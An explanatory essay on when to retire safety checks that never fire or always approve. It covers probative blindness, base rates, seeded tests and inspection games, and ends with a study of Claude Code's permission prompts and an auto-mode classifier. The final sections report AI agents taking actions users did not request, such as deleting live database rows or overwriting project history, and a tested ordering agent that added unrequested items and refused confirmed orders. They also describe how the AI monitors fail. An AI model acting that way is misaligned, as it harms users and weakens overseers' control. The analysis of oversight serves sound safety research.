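# Kill conditions for safety procedures: when to retire a check that never fires or always approves

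## What a kill condition is, and how a safety check becomes a formality

A kill condition is a rule, written in advance, that specifies what evidence will lead an organisation to repair, replace or retire one of its safety checks. Such rules are useful because people can keep filling in a form, and a reviewer can keep signing it, after the check has stopped being able to catch a dangerous case.

Suppose that before each school trip a teacher lists the hazards on a form (the road to cross, the pupil with an allergy, the number of adults) and the deputy head signs it. Over three years she signs 300 forms and sends none back. An inspector who opens the file will find a signed form for every trip, so the procedure will appear to be in order, but the file will not show whether the deputy head would ever have stopped a badly planned trip.

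A second invented school also has 300 trips, 6 of which have a serious flaw in the plan. Its deputy head sends back the forms for 4 of the 6 flawed plans and 15 of the 294 sound ones, 19 forms in total.

| Term | Meaning | At the second school |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Any step meant to prevent or catch a harm, such as an alarm, a review, an approval or a form | The form and the signature |
| Firing rate | The share of cases in which the control stops, flags or rejects something | 19 of 300, about 6% |
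| Approval rate | The share of cases a reviewer lets through (one minus the firing rate) | 281 of 300, about 94% |
| Prevalence | The share of cases that really contain the hazard | 6 of 300, or 2% |
| Sensitivity | The share of real hazards that the control catches | 4 of 6, about 67% |
| False-alarm rate | The share of harmless cases on which the control fires | 15 of 294, about 5% |

Anyone can get the firing rate and the approval rate from the school's file. Working out prevalence, sensitivity and the false-alarm rate requires knowing which trips were really dangerous, which is what the school uses the form to find out.

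A *rubber stamp* is a review whose verdict would be the same whether or not the case was dangerous. The approval rate alone cannot identify one, because it does not show what the reviewer would have done with a different case. A deputy head who reads 300 forms and signs them all because they are sound is not a rubber stamp, despite the 100% approval rate. The review would be a rubber stamp if the deputy head sent back every tenth form without reading any, even though the approval rate would fall to 90%.

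### Four explanations of silence

When a control never fires, there may be no hazard, because the teachers plan their trips well and would do so without it. The control may deter the hazard, because the teachers plan well knowing that someone will read the form. The control may be broken, or the person running it may not be paying attention. The record is the same in all four cases, but the right response differs. A check without a hazard can be retired, a deterrent should stay, a broken control needs repair, and an inattentive review needs a new design or a new reviewer.

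A 2019 gas leak in Odessa, Texas, shows how dangerous the broken kind can be. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2021) describes it in a safety bulletin. An employee was at a waterflood station, which pumps water into an oilfield, when a pump started automatically and released water containing hydrogen sulfide, a toxic gas. The gas killed him, and then his wife, who had come to look for him. The station had gas detectors and an alarm panel, but the warning light never came on. Some detectors were in test mode, which kept them from sending an alarm. Others were set correctly, but no signal from them reached the panel. AIChE points out that most safety devices sit idle while a plant runs normally, so a fault in one stays hidden.

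Successful prevention leaves just as little evidence. In the unsigned essay *The crash that didn't happen*, an engineer describes spending three weeks tending a monitoring system. At the end, the dashboards were green and the engineer could not say what the work had achieved. Drawing on a 2001 management paper by Repenning and Sterman about why quality programmes collapse, the essay explains that when such a programme works, nothing happens, and an uneventful month does not look like a result.

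### Probative blindness

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, call an activity probatively blind when it gives people confidence in safety out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. (In law, "probative" evidence helps to prove something.) They note that regulators typically assume an activity that demonstrates safety would also have revealed any danger. That assumption is false for a probatively blind activity.

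One of their examples is the Boeing 787 battery. In January 2013, battery failures nine days apart caused a fire in a 787 parked in Boston and forced another to make an emergency landing. Both failures began with a short circuit inside a lithium-ion cell. The manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had inspected every battery by hand and by CT scan for stray debris and wrinkles in the cell windings, and had rejected fewer than 1% of them. US accident investigators later found that the scanners' resolution was too low to show either defect. When they took apart batteries already in service, they found numerous defects. Because the inspection occasionally rejected a battery, a manager who retired only checks that never fired would have kept it.

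Rae and Alexander separate this failure from four others that turn up in accident reports. For probative blindness they require a specific activity, an intention or belief that the activity yields new information about safety, and no resulting change in what the decision makers believe. In their accident studies they also require a link to a cause of the accident. Take away any one of these and the failure is a different one:

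- Nobody carried out the activity. At the Deepwater Horizon oil well, which blew out in 2010, a team stood ready to run a further test of the cement seal and flew back to shore without running it.
- People did learn of the danger and then did too little. The organisation was, in the researchers' phrase, "neither blind nor safe".
- Nobody meant the activity to discover anything, as with a poster campaign.
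- The activity had no bearing on the accident, whatever else was wrong with it.

The debatable requirement is that the activity leaves beliefs unchanged. Rae and Alexander chose it over "led to a false belief" because people can usually judge whether a safety belief was true only in hindsight. But a sound inspection of a sound aircraft also changes nobody's beliefs. This isn't a problem in the case studies, because each ended in an accident and the hazard was certainly present. For a check in daily use, there is no accident to confirm that a hazard was present. They suggest asking how often safety activities lead to significant changes in design or operation. That is a good question, but the answer would also be "hardly ever" at a safe plant.

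### How checks decay

Some of the decay comes from how people review. Reviewers who face a pile of requests give each one less attention (*approval fatigue*). People who search for something that almost never turns up become more likely to miss it when it does. Reviewers who work with a machine's recommendation tend to accept it without checking it enough themselves (*automation bias*). Devices and settings also fail silently, as the detectors in Odessa did. Organisations have reasons to add a check after every mishap and few reasons to remove one, so procedures accumulate.

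Other pressures act on the whole organisation, as the 787 again shows. GS Yuasa had more than 14,000 similar cells in service and had never seen one overheat uncontrollably, so it expected no trouble. In the only such test it properly documented, it drove a steel nail through a cell to cause a short circuit, and concluded that the damage would not spread to other cells. Thales, which designed the battery subsystem, built its risk analysis on GS Yuasa's figures, and Boeing built on Thales's analysis. The US aviation regulator then reviewed a conclusion that three companies had endorsed on the basis of very little testing. The safety assessment estimated that a cell would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours, but both incidents came within the first 52,000.

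Rae and Alexander list seven such conditions. Besides strong prior belief, the list includes drifting from seeking safety to seeking compliance, defining success as finding no problems, and lacking the time or money to act on bad news. They offer these as cautious hypotheses, which seems right because they picked four disasters, analyzed them in hindsight, and did not compare them with projects where the same pressures did no harm.

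### Where the idea of a kill condition comes from

A kill condition for the school's form might read: if the deputy head signs more than one of five deliberately flawed forms by the end of July, the school will replace her signature with a phone call to the trip leader. The rule specifies the evidence, the date and the consequence.

A kill condition sets out what evidence will lead an organization to retire or replace a safety check. A *kill switch*, such as the pedal that brakes a tram when the driver's foot comes off it, stops a system. A kill condition for that pedal might be that the tram company will replace it if drivers are found wedging it down.

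The word "kill" comes from project management. In the Stage-Gate method of product development, senior managers meet at a "gate" after each stage and make a "go/kill" decision on the project, according to *The Stage-Gate® Product Innovation System*. But in a survey of 105 business units, summarised in University at Buffalo's *Decision Gate 9*, some firms' gates were little more than project reviews, and projects were rarely killed there. Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who writes on decisions, popularised the phrase "kill criteria" for signals that a person lists beforehand as reasons to quit. Her examples in Wharton's *It's Not You—It's Your Goals* (2023) use "unless", as in keep developing the product unless it misses these benchmarks within two months. The best criteria contain both a state and a date, according to the notes to her interview on the podcast Coaching for Leaders.

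Legislators use a stricter device, the sunset law, which ends an agency or programme automatically on a set date unless the legislature renews it. McMurtry (2002), in *Federal Sunset Proposals*, a report for the US Congress, identifies two parts, a deadline that forces a decision and a framework for reviewing past performance. A 1972 federal act ended advisory committees after two years unless someone formally renewed them. Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1982. In Colorado, a new regulatory body faces repeal within ten years, and a state office starts its review about two years before the date, according to LegiSource's *Sunset Review*. Before the term "sunset law" existed, William O. Douglas, as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, urged President Franklin Roosevelt to abolish every agency within ten years of its creation, before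 the industries it regulated could capture it. By Douglas's account, Roosevelt was delighted by the idea but did not act on it.

Under a sunset law, whoever wants to keep an agency must justify keeping it. A kill condition, as defined here, leaves the check in place until the named evidence appears. This is the more careful default for safety checks, because a forgotten expiry date could remove a check that still works.

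### Why the rule comes first

People who have put effort into something tend to stop too late. In McKinsey's *What poker pro Annie Duke can teach you about quitting on time*, Duke attributes this to not wanting to have wasted past effort and to the career risk of quitting. The career risk is probably worse for safety checks, because whoever retires one will get the blame for the next accident.

Experiments support fixing the rule beforehand, though they disagree on who should write it. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways to reduce people's commitment to losing projects. One of the three most effective was to set minimum targets and change policy if the project missed them. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, gave senior executives a failing product launch and tested five decision aids. Better information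 helped little, and so did a stopping rule that the executives had set for themselves, a result that Boulding and colleagues contrast with Simonson and Staw's. The executives distorted the information they received so that the launch looked more successful than it was. The two most effective aids were a predetermined rule and handing the decision to somebody new, which did marginally better. No aid eliminated the bias. These experiments concerned product launches, so the effect sizes may not carry over to alarms and inspections. Still, the 1997 result is a reason not to let the owner of a check both write its kill condition and judge whether the check has met it.

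A fixed rule also guards against the opposite temptation, to explain away a bad result. On Deepwater Horizon, the crew tested the cement seal by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe. The seal passed only if no fluid flowed and the pressure did not rise. In the early attempts the pressure rose, and the crew blamed a "bladder effect", in which the pipe is squeezed from outside. They then measured a different pipe, found its pressure low and steady, and called the test a success even though the drill pipe was still at high pressure. By the test's own criteria, strictly applied, it had failed. Eleven people died in the blowout. The crew had set a criterion in advance but argued their way around it, so a written rule also needs somebody with the standing to insist on it.

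### What the rule can measure

A *firing-rate criterion* triggers on how often the control fires. For example, an approval step might be reviewed if it has rejected nothing in a year. This criterion is easy to use because the numbers are already on file, but it does not show which of the four explanations for silence applies. An *outcome-based criterion* triggers on whether the control changes decisions or reduces harm. This is closer to what people want to know but harder to establish, because someone has to work out what would have happened without the control.

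In *The Tax on the Happy Path*, the programmer Christopher Meiklejohn (2026) reports using something close to an outcome-based kill condition on a gate that AI coding agents had to pass before their code could move on. He counted the problems that the gate caught and no later check would have caught. The count stayed at zero while the cost rose with every piece of work, so he removed the gate. A gate can fire every day and still score zero on this measure if later checks would catch the same problems. If one of those checks breaks, the gate he removed might have been the only one left to catch them.

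Sunset laws show how far the two kinds of criterion can diverge. McMurtry reports that by 1990, 12 of the 36 states had stopped using theirs, partly because of cost and lobbying and partly because the reviews had not terminated the agencies that people expected them to, which is a firing-rate judgement. According to the study she takes these figures from, the reviews also led to some terminations and, more importantly, to many changes that made agencies more accountable and efficient. States that were satisfied with their sunset laws tended to play down termination as a goal and use the reviews for evaluation. The threat of abolition gave the reviews their force, even where legislatures seldom carried it out.

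## What silence and constant approval can prove

A control fires on some dangerous cases and on some harmless ones, so its firing rate depends on how many of each come in. Write p for prevalence, s for sensitivity and a for the false-alarm rate. Dangerous cases contribute p·s to the firing rate f, and harmless cases contribute (1 − p)·a:

f = p·s + (1 − p)·a

For the school with 6 flawed plans in 300, this gives 0.02 × 0.67 + 0.98 × 0.05, or about 6%, which matches the 19 forms the deputy head sent back. The school's file records only f, and many combinations of p, s and a would produce it.

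Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the same equation and solve it for prevalence, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. In the notation used here:

p = (f − a) / (s − a)

In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, this kind of test had caught 94% of infections and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates gives a prevalence of 2.4%, which would mean that more than half of the positive results were false alarms. The estimate is very rough (its standard error is 3.7 percentage points), mostly because the validation study had so few uninfected people. But when a hazard is rare,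 most of the alarms from even an accurate test can be false.

The correction fails when s equals a, because the control is then as likely to fire on a harmless case as on a dangerous one. For the deputy head who sends back every tenth form unread, s and a are both 10%.

Researchers now apply the formula to AI systems that grade the output of other AI systems. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both estimate s and a from a calibration set, which is a batch of cases with known right answers. Without such a set, s and a would have to be guessed.

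### A year without a firing

An approval step that handles 10,000 requests a year and stopped none last year might still have a true firing rate above zero. If it fires on each request independently with probability f, the chance of a year without a firing is (1 − f)^10,000. That chance drops to 5% when f reaches about 0.03%, so a higher rate would be hard to reconcile with the record.

After n cases without an event, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/n, a shortcut called the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to fellow surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no serious complications. They collected published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the upper limit ranged from 4 to 120 per 1,000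 operations.

The limit for the approval step is 3 in 10,000. If the control gives no false alarms, f is p·s. The limit then fits a perfect control (s = 1) with a prevalence of 0.03%, or three dangerous requests in an average year, all of them stopped. It also fits a nearly blind control (s = 5%) with a prevalence of 0.6%, or 60 dangerous requests, of which 57 go through. A longer record does not help distinguish between these cases. Ten silent years would lower the limit on p·s to 0.003%, but a high prevalence would still fit if the control were blind enough.

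Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a real blind gate that checked an AI agent taking food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The gate failed none of the conversations in a batch of 100 tests, but human review of the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects. The agent's typical faults included adding items the customer had not asked for and refusing to place confirmed orders. When f is zero, the Rogan-Gladen correction returns a prevalence of zero or less, however many defects there are. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can bound the true defect rate from a silent gate without independent data.

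The cause was that nobody had connected the gate to the notes of the language model that read every conversation. In a set of 220 conversations, the model noted a suspected bug in 125. The gate failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, it fired 121 times, every time because the agent had not responded. That 32% firing rate would have made the gate look active to a manager, but it had not caught a single fault in what the agent said or did.

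The study covered one product, its test scenarios favoured difficult conversations, and a single analyst made the count of 23. These limits don't affect the finding that the connection was missing, because the researchers established that by reading the code. An organisation that can inspect a control's mechanism directly should do so before turning to statistics.

### How far a silent year should shift opinion

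Silence is still some evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its weight. Suppose the organisation knows from other sources that 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous, and that the control gives no false alarms. It considers the control equally likely to be good (s = 0.9) or nearly useless (s = 0.05).

A good control will be silent in 41% of years, because the one dangerous request expected each year often doesn't arrive. A nearly dead control will be silent in 95% of years. After one silent year, the probability that the control is good is 0.41 / (0.41 + 0.95), or 30%, down from 50%. That is reason to investigate the control but hardly enough to scrap it. The probability falls to 15% after a second silent year and 7% after a third.

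These numbers depend heavily on the prevalence:

| Dangerous requests | Silent years, good control | Silent years, nearly dead control | Probability of "good" after one silent year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 61% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 41% | 95% | 30% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% | 99.5% | 48% |

A year in which a control never fires almost proves that it is broken if the hazard is common, but is nearly worthless as evidence if the hazard is very rare. So it is reasonable to judge a control by how often it fires only where someone has independent grounds for thinking that dangerous cases arrive regularly.

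The starting opinion also matters. Someone who was 90% sure that the control was good should still be 79% sure after the silent year in the middle row. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that different neutral priors can give conflicting advice when the count is zero, so starting from a neutral prior is less objective than it may look. After 10,000 requests without a firing, the standard uniform prior gives an expected firing rate of about 1 in 10,000, and the Jeffreys prior, also standard, gives half that. The paper recommends openly including the available information in the prior, which in practice means writing down how common people believe the hazard to be and why.

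Silence is much more informative when a control sometimes raises false alarms. Suppose a working control wrongly stops 1 in 1,000 harmless requests and sees 10,000 of them a year. It should raise about ten false alarms a year, and the chance of a completely silent year is below 1 in 10,000. If such a control goes quiet, something has probably failed. False alarms show only that the control still reacts to something, though. The ordering agent's gate reacted promptly to missing responses but missed everything else that was wrong with the conversations.

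### What a quiet control is worth

A control can be silent in most years and still be a bargain. Its value is the harm it averts, minus the cost of checking and the cost of false alarms. Let H be the cost of one harm, c the cost of one check and F the cost of one false alarm. The value per request is:

p·s·H − c − (1 − p)·a·F

At the same prevalence of 1 in 10,000, with a check costing $5 and a harm costing $500,000, a control with no false alarms breaks even when p·s·H = c. The break-even sensitivity is therefore c / (p·H) = 5 / 50, or 10%. Checking costs $50,000 a year. In an average year, a good control (s = 0.9) averts $450,000 of harm, while a nearly dead one (s = 0.05) averts $25,000 and so loses money. A control that catches one dangerous request in five is silent in 82% of years but still gains $50,000 a year on average, so retiring it after a quiet year or two would forfeit that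 gain.

If the control also stops 1% of harmless requests and each false alarm costs $100 in delay, false alarms add about $1 per request and raise the break-even sensitivity to 12%. Prevalence matters more, because if only 1 request in 100,000 is dangerous, a perfect control would only break even.

The harm term should include only harms that no later check would have caught, which was the count Meiklejohn kept for his coding gate. It should also use a best estimate of the catches, not the upper limit from the rule of three. At three catches a year and $500,000 each, that limit would credit the control with $1.5 million in a year when it caught nothing. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits chosen out of caution can backfire in this way when used in decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such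 limits compounds the pessimism.

### How many planted hazards it takes

All of this requires a value for s. A *seeded test*, which plants a known hazard among ordinary cases, supplies one, so no one has to wait for real hazards. A control with sensitivity s misses n independent seeds in a row with probability (1 − s)^n, which is the surgeons' equation with missed seeds in place of uneventful operations. If the control misses every seed and that probability is below 0.05, the tester can reject the claim that its sensitivity is s or better, at the usual 5% level.

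| Sensitivity to rule out | Seeds needed, if the control misses every one |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 |
| 40% | 6 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |

Twenty-nine straight missed seeds would show that the approval step's sensitivity is below its break-even level of 10%. Telling a good control from a nearly dead one takes far fewer seeds. Starting from even odds, one missed seed lowers the probability that the control is good to about 10%, a drop that would take between two and three years of silence. One caught seed would instead raise it to 95%. Silence can never raise it, because it always counts at least slightly against the control.

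The table applies only when the control misses every seed. If the control catches one, the tester needs 46 seeds rather than 29 to rule out a sensitivity of 10%. A control with a true sensitivity of 5% will catch at least one of 29 seeds about three times in four, so a rule that requires 29 misses out of 29 will usually fail to retire it. The tester should fix the number of seeds and the number of permitted catches beforehand, and can do so in a written kill condition. Planting more seeds until the result comes out right makes the 5% error rate meaningless.

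The seeds also have to resemble the real hazard. Edwards and colleagues similarly require that estimates from medical validation data carry over to the people in the main study. The seeds need to be independent of one another too. Zhang and colleagues treat their 23 missed defects much like seeds and put an upper limit of 13% on the gate's sensitivity, but the gate missed them all for the same reason, so the later misses added very little evidence. Likewise, 29 copies of one trick would show only whether a reviewer knows that trick.

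Rereading a sample of approved requests is an alternative that uses real cases and works well for common defects. If 300 approved requests turn out to have no problem, the rule of three puts the share of approvals that missed a hazard below 1%. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would mean rereading 30,000 requests, three years' worth, and finding nothing. For rare hazards, seeds take much less work.

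### Who decides what the reviewer sees

Past records also mislead because people screen their requests before submitting them. Suppose teams draft 10,099 requests in a year, 100 of them dangerous, and drop 99 of the dangerous ones because they expect a refusal. The reviewer then receives 10,000 requests, only one of them dangerous, and will approve nearly all however carefully she reads. A surveillance court that approves almost every application may do so partly because lawyers hold back the weak ones.

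Legal scholars have studied this kind of selection since *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) argued that the disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes. In its model, each side estimates, with some error, where the defendant's conduct falls relative to the legal standard. When the conduct was clearly lawful or clearly unlawful, both sides foresee the result and settle. Near the standard, small errors lead to large disagreements about who will win. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, a 2025 review by Klerman and Lee, gives an example in which the two sides' estimates are one standard deviation apart. If the plaintiff's estimate falls right on the legal standard, the sides differ by 34 percentage points on the plaintiff's chance of winning. If it falls two standard deviations away, they differ by only 2 points. Trials therefore tend to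 be close cases, and Priest and Klein predicted that under certain conditions plaintiffs would win about half of them, whatever the legal standard.

The prediction of 50% has only modest support, according to Klerman and Lee, but the evidence for selection itself is strong. In one study they describe, experts read the files of medical malpractice claims, including those that had settled. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of the claims that involved no error. So a researcher who looked only at trials would have underestimated how often patients had a good case. A study of contingent-fee cases in New York City found little or no selection, which is a reason to check for it rather than assume it.

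Selection should push an approval rate further than a win rate. A dispute goes to trial only if the two sides disagree about the outcome, which favours close cases, whereas an application needs only an applicant who expects a yes, which favours safe ones.

Klerman and Lee show that comparing win rates across decision makers or over time can be informative. Priest and Klein had thought selection so strong that win rates allowed no conclusions about the law or the judges. For a review step, the obvious comparison is between reviewers who are assigned requests at random. If one rejects 3% and another rejects none over thousands of requests, the submitters' filtering cannot explain the difference, because both reviewers receive the same mixture.

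An organisation could also run a test by slipping a few withdrawn requests back into the reviewer's pile. Thirteenth-century courts did something similar. Private prosecutors and defendants could at first settle a criminal case out of court, but judges then began taking jury verdicts even in settled cases. For a while, therefore, verdicts in both kinds of case are on record, and the guilty rates differed by more than a factor of two (82% and 37%).

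### Checks that deter

If teams drop dangerous requests because they expect the reviewer to refuse them, this filtering is partly due to the review and may stop when the review ends. Game theorists model this as an *inspection game*. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field from arms control in the 1960s to auditing and environmental monitoring.

The simplest version, described in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009), has two players. One chooses whether to break a rule, and the other chooses whether to inspect. Breaking the rule adds g to the first player's payoff, but an inspected offender also loses a penalty q, larger than g. Inspecting subtracts k from the inspector's payoff and adds a reward r, larger than k, if the first player broke the rule. Each cell below gives the first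 player's payoff, then the inspector's.

| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Break the rule | g − q, r − k | g, 0 |
| Comply | 0, −k | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the first player always complies, the inspector will stop inspecting. The first player then does better by breaking the rule, which makes inspection worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, both players choose at random, each at a rate that makes the other's two options equally good. Let x be the rate of violations. The inspector expects x·r − k from inspecting and 0 from not inspecting, so x must equal k/r. Let y be the rate of inspections. The first player expects g − y·q from breaking the rule and 0 from complying, so y must equal g/q.

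At the violation rate k/r, what the inspections catch is worth exactly what they cost. With inspections at $5 and each catch worth $500,000, that rate is 1 in 100,000, the same prevalence at which the perfect control above broke even. In this model nobody would comply without inspections, because an offence that no one inspects for is always worth committing. An accountant who valued the inspections only by what they caught would miss this deterrent effect and might well recommend ending them.

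Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, model players who copy whoever is doing better. Once the violation rate falls below k/r, inspecting is no longer worthwhile, so inspectors stop, and violations rise until inspecting is worthwhile again. In large populations, the violation and inspection rates cycle. With very few inspectors, if violations start out rare, inspection tends to die out and everybody ends up breaking the rule.

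People in laboratories do not follow the equilibrium closely. It implies, oddly, that a heavier penalty will reduce inspections but not violations. Rauhut and Junker tested this with 196 people over 30 rounds, in which some could steal from each other and others could pay to inspect them. The equilibrium predicted that people would steal half the time under either penalty, and that the inspection rate would fall from 83% under the light penalty to 20% under the heavy one. The heavier penalty reduced inspections by less than predicted, and it also reduced theft. The experiment still supports the more basic claim that people respond to the risk of getting caught.

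Deterrence increases the value of a control. Suppose that removing the approval step would raise the number of dangerous requests from one a year to three. A good control then averts 2.9 harms a year rather than 0.9. Even a control that catches almost nothing averts about two, worth about $1 million, as long as submitters believe it works. A seeded test would reveal its low sensitivity but would not measure this benefit. Inspection does not deter hazards such as a flaw inside a battery cell, so their prevalence will stay the same when the check is removed.

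The surest way to learn whether a check deters people is to see what happens without it. Houston used cameras at 66 intersections to catch drivers running red lights, until residents voted in November 2010 to ban them. The economists Justin Gallagher and Paul Fisher analysed accident records from before, during and after the programme. They reported in Scientific American that angle accidents, in which one car hits the side of another, rose by 26% after the programme ended. This suggests the cameras had been deterring drivers from running red lights.

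The cameras had also been causing accidents. Case Western Reserve University's *Red light cameras don't reduce traffic accidents or improve public safety* reports that drivers braked hard at yellow lights to avoid a fine, and that the cameras led to 18% more accidents of other kinds. According to the American Economic Association's summary, extra rear-end crashes completely offset the fall in side-on collisions. A city that counted only the accidents the cameras were meant to prevent would have concluded that the ban was a mistake.

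## Permission prompts for AI coding agents

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model writes code, edits files and runs commands on a computer. A bad command can wipe a database or publish a password, so many agents show the user the command and wait for approval before running it. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, dropped this pause as the default for subscribers on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Its logs showed that people approved nearly everything. It also had far better evidence from testing whether 1,053 people would refuse a dangerous command when shown one.

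### What users did with the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the original default as deliberately conservative. The user had to approve every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Users could tell the program not to ask again about certain commands, or they could turn off all prompts, though Anthropic recommends turning them all off only on isolated machines.

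In March 2026, Anthropic reported in its engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and warned that approving so many leads to approval fatigue. Anthropic put the figure at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published on August 7, 2026. The rate could have risen because users grew wearier, the agent behaved better or the mix of commands changed.

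Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands that an attentive user would approve too. But it points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work. Vonk (2026) argues in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that this contrast makes the 97% approval rate meaningful. The contrast does show that users don't agree to whatever the program shows them. But people can reject a plan simply because they wanted something else built, and most of the commands that carry out an agreed plan deserve approval, so a careful user could easily reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands.

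Users' settings are stronger evidence of fatigue, because people took deliberate steps to stop the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any shell command and another 43% who allowed any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. For many users, therefore, removing the prompts would take away little human review.

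### The classifier that took over

In March, Anthropic introduced an alternative called auto mode, in which a *classifier* takes over most of the approvals. The classifier here is a second language model that decides whether to allow or block an action. As Anthropic described the design at the time, actions that only read files run without the classifier's approval, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo later. The classifier examines the rest, including shell commands and requests to websites.

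The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, which reasons about them at length. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision.

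When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user still decides when the classifier keeps blocking actions, but has far fewer decisions to make overall.

From August 14, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had set a different default. Business customers on other plans could opt in, and Anthropic planned to switch them over within about a month. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the starting mode in the terminal and VS Code on every plan from version 2.1.283. Manual approval remains available, and the page describes it as best for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

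In an update dated October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached their organisations. Anthropic noted that the published safety data are specific to Claude Code. A test with dangerous shell commands is weaker evidence about apps where the agent mostly does other things.

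### One dangerous command in each session

The tester study was a seeded test with one seed per person. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research firm and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed.

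The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%. In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in 6 cases the tester refused one that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
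| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A system that stopped a command whenever the person rejected it or the classifier flagged it would have caught 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone caught 89.0%. Adding the person to the classifier therefore raised the catch rate by 0.6 percentage points, or one extra catch for every 176 dangerous commands, while adding the classifier to the person raised it by 76 points. Meiklejohn judged his coding gate by a similar count.

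The testers also did worse on the commands that the classifier missed, refusing only 5% of them (6 of 116) compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The 5% is a rough estimate because it rests on only six refusals, and the misses may have come from a few commands that many testers saw. It still suggests that a second check can add less than its own catch rate implies, because both checks may miss the same cases.

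Even with a known catch rate, the logs would be weak evidence of how many prompts were dangerous. If real users catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, a 3% refusal rate could mean that anywhere from 0% to 22% of prompts were dangerous. At 22%, every refusal would be correct, but users would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but some of it could reflect who was still being counted, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because even early in a session people approved about five out of six clearly dangerous commands. Requiring a break after 20 prompts might keep the refusal rate near 17%, which would still be a poor safety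 check.

### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A language model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 0 meant a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action rated 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode.

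This comparison benefits from using real harms, but users chose their own mode. If people keep manual approval for their most sensitive work, as the documentation now suggests, an agent can do more damage in manual sessions, and those sessions will look worse even if both checks are equally good. The opposite bias is also possible. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* claims that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, and a longer run gives an agent more chances to do harm. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flagged. If they flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto-mode figure would fall even if the two modes were equally safe. The result agrees with the tester study, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

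In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. The engineers tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

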